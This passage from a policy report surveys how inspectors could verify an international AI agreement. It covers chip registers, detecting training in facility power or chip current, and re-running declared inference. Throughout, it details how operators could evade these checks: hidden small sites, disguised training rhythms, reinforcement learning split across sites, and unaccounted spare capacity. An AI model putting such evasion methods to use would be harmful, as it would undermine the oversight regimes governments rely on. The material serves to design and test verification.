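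Tracking is also harder because deployment can spread to smaller data centres and a few very large tasks hardly change the total. Ord doubts that governments could solve this by adding inference to a compute threshold. He argues that existing thresholds identify dangerous objects, while one that included inference would depend on how people use them. The same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on the task.

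The early halt to training that Scher and colleagues propose would avoid most of these more invasive controls, because people could keep using existing models without being monitored. The halt would have to come before any model can substantially automate AI development or cause a catastrophe through inference. It would help little if a government acted too late, because a ban on further training doesn't stop people from running the dangerous model.

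Substantial automation of AI development may arrive first. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research that Claude leads rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That is far from full automation, but the increase makes it risky to design an agreement that assumes inference will never need limits.

Controls on inference also differ in how much they intrude. Counting the compute a few companies use for their own research doesn't involve customers' prompts, but recording the public's budgets and identities affects millions of people. Governments could begin with a register of chips, monthly inference totals and separate figures for internal research. Companies could keep customer and budget records themselves for a fixed period, and release them only when an investigator has evidence about a particular account.

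## Checking what chips declared for inference are doing

A register of chips and a record of monthly inference totals are only as reliable as the declarations behind them. An operator could declare a data centre for inference, which a training ban would allow, and use it to train a prohibited model. To rule this out, inspectors have to check whether they know about all the relevant chips, whether those chips are training models or running them, and whether the declared model produced the declared outputs. Each check needs its own evidence, because even a perfect sensor on every declared chip would not detect an undeclared data centre, and a chip that only runs models may be running a prohibited one.

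### Finding all the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. If an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing chips would remain unaccounted for even after more owners were traced, so a hidden cluster could contain roughly a million chips at most.

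Small sites are hard to find because they look ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. The search program behind the 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection missed all four data centres below that limit in its test sample. If an operator is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection.

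In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation to argue that a developer could also spread a large training run over many hidden sites, each too small for governments to require its registration. Rahman recommends limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered hardware, and combining chip registers with whistleblower programmes and inspections.

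### Why training has a rhythm

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use power consumption to help tell training from inference. When many chips train a model together, each processes its own share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange their results before starting the next step. Calculation draws more power than the exchange, so the whole facility's power consumption rises and falls about once a second. In a power model that Ko and Zhu published in 2025, calculation takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

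Chips serving many users don't work in a steady rhythm, because the software adds new requests to a batch and removes finished ones at every step. Separate groups of chips also serve their own users without waiting for each other, so their fluctuations partly cancel out.

Training also looks different from inference on a single chip. Each training step includes a backward pass through the network and ends with an update of the parameters, and inference does neither. The update appears as a brief dip in power because the chip mostly moves data through its memory during it.

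### Detecting training from a facility's power supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a facility's power supply could detect this rhythm. They simulated data centres that mainly ran either training or inference, with a few small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background of both.

The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. It then looks for the strongest path through the frames that changes frequency slowly. The score is

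V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here n is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the index of the frequency band that the path occupies in frame j. L measures how far that band's level is above the typical level in its frame, on a log scale. The last term subtracts a penalty each time the path changes band, and the maximum is over all possible paths. Training produces a strong tone that persists from frame to frame, so it scores higher than the irregular fluctuations of inference.

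The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested operators who tried to disguise the rhythm. The strongest concealment hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Real runs last much longer, so the researchers added a test that combines evidence over time, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. After a day, it had detected 87% of the simulated runs that used this concealment. The combined test also helps honest operators, because a 1% false-alarm rate on each five-minute recording would produce about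 three false alarms a day at every site.

Concealment also made training less efficient. In an experiment with a small language model, the same method required 93% more compute to reach the same loss. No one has measured that penalty for a frontier model.

The main limitation is that Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. Ko and Zhu based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and did not check it against real power data. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to protect the electricity grid could also hide the rhythm, unless inspectors put a meter between that equipment and the chips.

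The method detects a rhythm that workloads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested their detectors on five simulated non-training workloads with a similar cycle, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals. The detectors classified at least 97% of the recordings as training. Real servers that process large batches of documents might cause the same false alarm. If an agreement allows small training runs, inspectors would also have to work out whether a detected rhythm came from a permitted run or a prohibited one.

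### Sensors closer to the chip

Sensors on individual chips can pick up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 1,610 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not in its training data.

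Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into the chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar measurements once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, using up to eight chips at once. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and did almost as well on chip types missing from its training data. But it misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce roughly 300 false flags every 30 seconds, so inspectors would have to combine results across chips and over time.

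Anyone who controls a chip's software could also report false counter values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say the chip needs a protected way to read the counters, a signed channel for sending the readings, and a check that no one has replaced the monitoring software. An external probe does not depend on the operator's software, but inspectors need physical access to install and guard it.

Both classifiers were trained on examples of prohibited work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead built a model only from recordings of work the operator had declared, and flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it generated text, read prompts, trained a small model, did non-AI work or sat idle. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training recordings, including several kinds of disguised training.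 When run continuously, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, usually about three seconds after training began.

| Study | What it measured | Test conditions | Detection without concealment | Hardest concealment tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | Simulation, five-minute recordings | At least 96% of runs | 27% of recordings; 87% of runs over a day |
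| Kimpson | Supply current of one chip, about 200,000 readings a second | One H200 and one small model | At least 99.9% of training recordings | At least 99.9% of recordings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one chip, about 10 million readings a second | One H200 and 17 models | 97% overall accuracy | 48% to 88%; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters, one reading a second | Nine models of chip, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% overall accuracy | 43% |

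The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each study tested different kinds of concealment. Kimpson did not test the kind that reduced detection most in the other two chip studies. Rahman and Tajdari made their test especially hard by giving some of their simulated evaders access to an earlier version of the classifier.

High accuracy in one laboratory also may not carry over to another. Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. One missed an entire hidden training run, and the other detected it but also classified all of the declared prompt reading as training.

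To check chips against declared work, inspectors need recordings of every kind of work the operator declares. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. The recordings also need to cover more than one day, since a model based on a single day's recordings flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. A large company that serves many models would need far more recordings than this experiment did.

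Errors in the reference recordings can also make the monitor fail without warning. In one test, it missed all 188 hidden periods of training and raised no alarms on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor on known training. Such a test would reveal this fault, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training, while the working one flagged 100%.

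The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarms on declared text generation, but the test lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate could be as high as six alarms an hour on one chip.

### Would these methods catch reinforcement learning?

None of these four studies tested reinforcement learning. This matters because generating answers is inference, and it can make up a large share of a reinforcement-learning run. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings covered only the kind of computation a model does when it reads a prompt, not text generation. Kimpson and colleagues say their method applies only to synchronised training with a rhythm in the range they searched.

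DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how different the power pattern could be. DeepSeek generated a new batch of answers about every 18 minutes and used each batch for 16 parameter updates. If the chips worked as efficiently during the updates as in pre-training, the 16 updates took about 45 to 90 seconds in total. For the rest of the 18 minutes, the chips were generating and scoring answers or waiting for the longest ones to finish.

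Most five-minute recordings of such a run would therefore contain no parameter updates. Each update would take roughly three to five seconds, while the facility method searches for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. It might still detect shorter cycles of communication within each update. These bursts of updates would also recur about 80 times a day, so a method designed to detect recurring bursts might work well. But nobody can infer the detection rate for reinforcement learning from the 96% rate for ordinary training.

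A probe on each chip would probably do better if the same chips both generated answers and updated the parameters. Kimpson's monitor detected training periods as short as five seconds within declared text generation. Rahman and Tajdari also tested runs that mixed training with much more inference. Their classifier detected 87% of these runs on average when its training data included none like them, and almost all of them when several chips were training together. These results are encouraging, but both studies used ordinary training rather than reinforcement learning.

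Developers can also divide the work between different chips, and even between sites. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on computers contributed from around the world. Contributors' machines generated answers and sent them to a separate group of training machines, which updated the parameters and distributed the new version. Meanwhile, the contributors' machines kept generating answers with a slightly older version. Rahman thinks reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because pre-training requires more communication.

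A power sensor could not distinguish a site that only generates answers for training from one doing ordinary inference, since the chips never run backward passes or update the network's parameters. A developer who trains on one in ten of the generated answers spends about 77% of the run's compute on generation, according to the formula for reinforcement-learning compute given earlier. An inspector who counted only the chips classified as training would then underestimate the run's compute by a factor of about four.

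Other evidence could reveal what the generating site was doing. The site would keep receiving new versions of the model, whereas a service for ordinary customers needs new parameters only when the company updates its product. Each version of a model of INTELLECT-2's size takes about 64 gigabytes if the developer stores each parameter in two bytes. The request logs might also show the same question many times, since R1-Zero, for example, made 16 attempts at each problem, and the answers would all go to the training site.

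| Where the developer does the work | What a power sensor could detect | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same chips generate answers and update parameters | Short periods of training between long periods of inference | Repeated questions and frequent changes to the model |
| Separate chips at one site | Training on one group of chips and inference on the other | Answers moving to the training chips and new parameters moving back |
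| Separate sites | Training at one site and only inference at the others | Regular transfers of new parameters between sites |

Generating data for a later training run is harder to recognise. The model doesn't change while it generates the data, so the site needs no regular deliveries of new parameters. Someone could store the data for months before training on it elsewhere. Even if sensors correctly showed that the chips were doing inference, inspectors would still have to find out who received the outputs and how they used them.

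### Re-running declared inference

To check which model a site is running, inspectors can repeat a sample of its work on hardware they trust:

1. The operator gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the declared model, so that it cannot substitute another model later.
2. The operator records each request and answer, the version of the model, its settings and the random numbers it used to choose words. It also gives the inspectors a fingerprint of these records.
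3. The inspectors choose a random sample only after they have received the fingerprints.
4. A computer that both sides trust runs the declared model on the sample.
5. The inspectors compare the results and investigate any differences too large to be ordinary calculation errors.

The chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the share of records that are false and n is the sample size. If 1% are false and the comparison always recognises them, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% are false, the inspectors need about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

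The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences. A computer rounds the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip and on how the server groups requests. The difference usually has no visible effect, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that word may then be different.

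Inspectors can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded answer back into the model instead of generating a new one. For each token, they check whether the declared model could plausibly have chosen it after the same preceding text. That way, one slightly different choice doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens. This is also faster than regenerating the answer one token at a time.

Karvonen and colleagues developed this approach in their 2025 paper *DiFR*. By reusing the original run's random numbers, they needed at most 300 tokens to distinguish a model from a version compressed to four bits per parameter. Their AUC was above 0.999, meaning a randomly chosen answer from the compressed model looked more suspicious than one from the original more than 99.9% of the time. With compact records of the model's internal calculations, they achieved the same result from only two tokens.

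Prime Intellect used a related method, TOPLOC, to check the answers that contributors submitted during INTELLECT-2. Ong and colleagues, who introduced TOPLOC in 2025, reported no false accusations and no missed changes in their tests. The method stores 258 bytes of evidence for every 32 tokens. INTELLECT-2 shows that a developer can verify large amounts of text generated on machines it does not control, but Prime Intellect was trying to catch faulty or dishonest contributors, not a government hiding a training run.

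Checks that do not repeat the work have been less accurate. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a 2026 method that uses detailed performance counters to identify which family of models a chip is running. It was correct 87% to 93% of the time, but collecting the counters increased the running time by 1,200% to 5,300%. That slowdown would be acceptable only for a small sample.

Re-running the declared work, even perfectly, proves only that this work was genuine. An operator could answer every customer with the declared model and use the remaining capacity for undeclared work. Inspectors therefore also have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in the same period.

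This comparison has to be precise. If inspectors cannot account for 10% of the capacity of a site with 10,000 H100s, an operator who used that capacity for training at 30% of the chips' rated speed could perform 10²³ FLOP in about four days and 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. MIRI's draft treaty sets its post-training limit at 10²³ FLOP and its main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Re-running the declared work can make the comparison more precise by showing how much time and power that work needs. Kimpson notes that power readings put a much tighter limit on hidden computation once inspectors can repeat the declared work.

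Re-running recorded queries on the original model can reveal that an operator has changed it through undeclared reinforcement learning. After enough updates, the recorded answers will no longer match the original model's, although the first few updates may be too small to notice. If an operator uses an unchanged model to generate training data, however, every answer will pass the check.

### How the verification proposals combine these checks

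Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's 2024 report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describes two ways to use signals from chips. Inspectors can train a classifier on examples of permitted and prohibited work, or record the permitted work and look for anything that differs from it. Kimpson's experiment tested the second method. Scher and Thiergart say that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. The adversary they consider is a well-resourced state that can run any software it likes, which is much stronger than the one Kimpson tested.

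Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices, such as power sensors and network taps that record data passing between chips. The other three rely on people, through methods such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. If one layer fails, another may still expose a violation. Network taps would be especially useful for detecting reinforcement learning, since they could reveal the regular movement of answers and new parameters. Baker and colleagues say that many of the necessary technologies still have to be built or tested against determined opponents.

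Harack and colleagues published a similarly broad proposal, *Verification for International AI Governance*, in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, all three proposals include chip registers, satellite surveillance, on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors on and outside the chips, and cryptographic proofs of which training runs took place. The proposals by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues also include re-running declared work, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not list for Harack and colleagues.

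An agreement that began soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and records of where chips are. Operators could add power meters to existing data centres, but the meters first need testing on large training and reinforcement-learning runs. Re-running has shown promising results for detecting altered models, but inspectors would still need a trusted computer that protects the operator's parameters and the customers' prompts. Where inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, MIRI's draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to check that they stay off.
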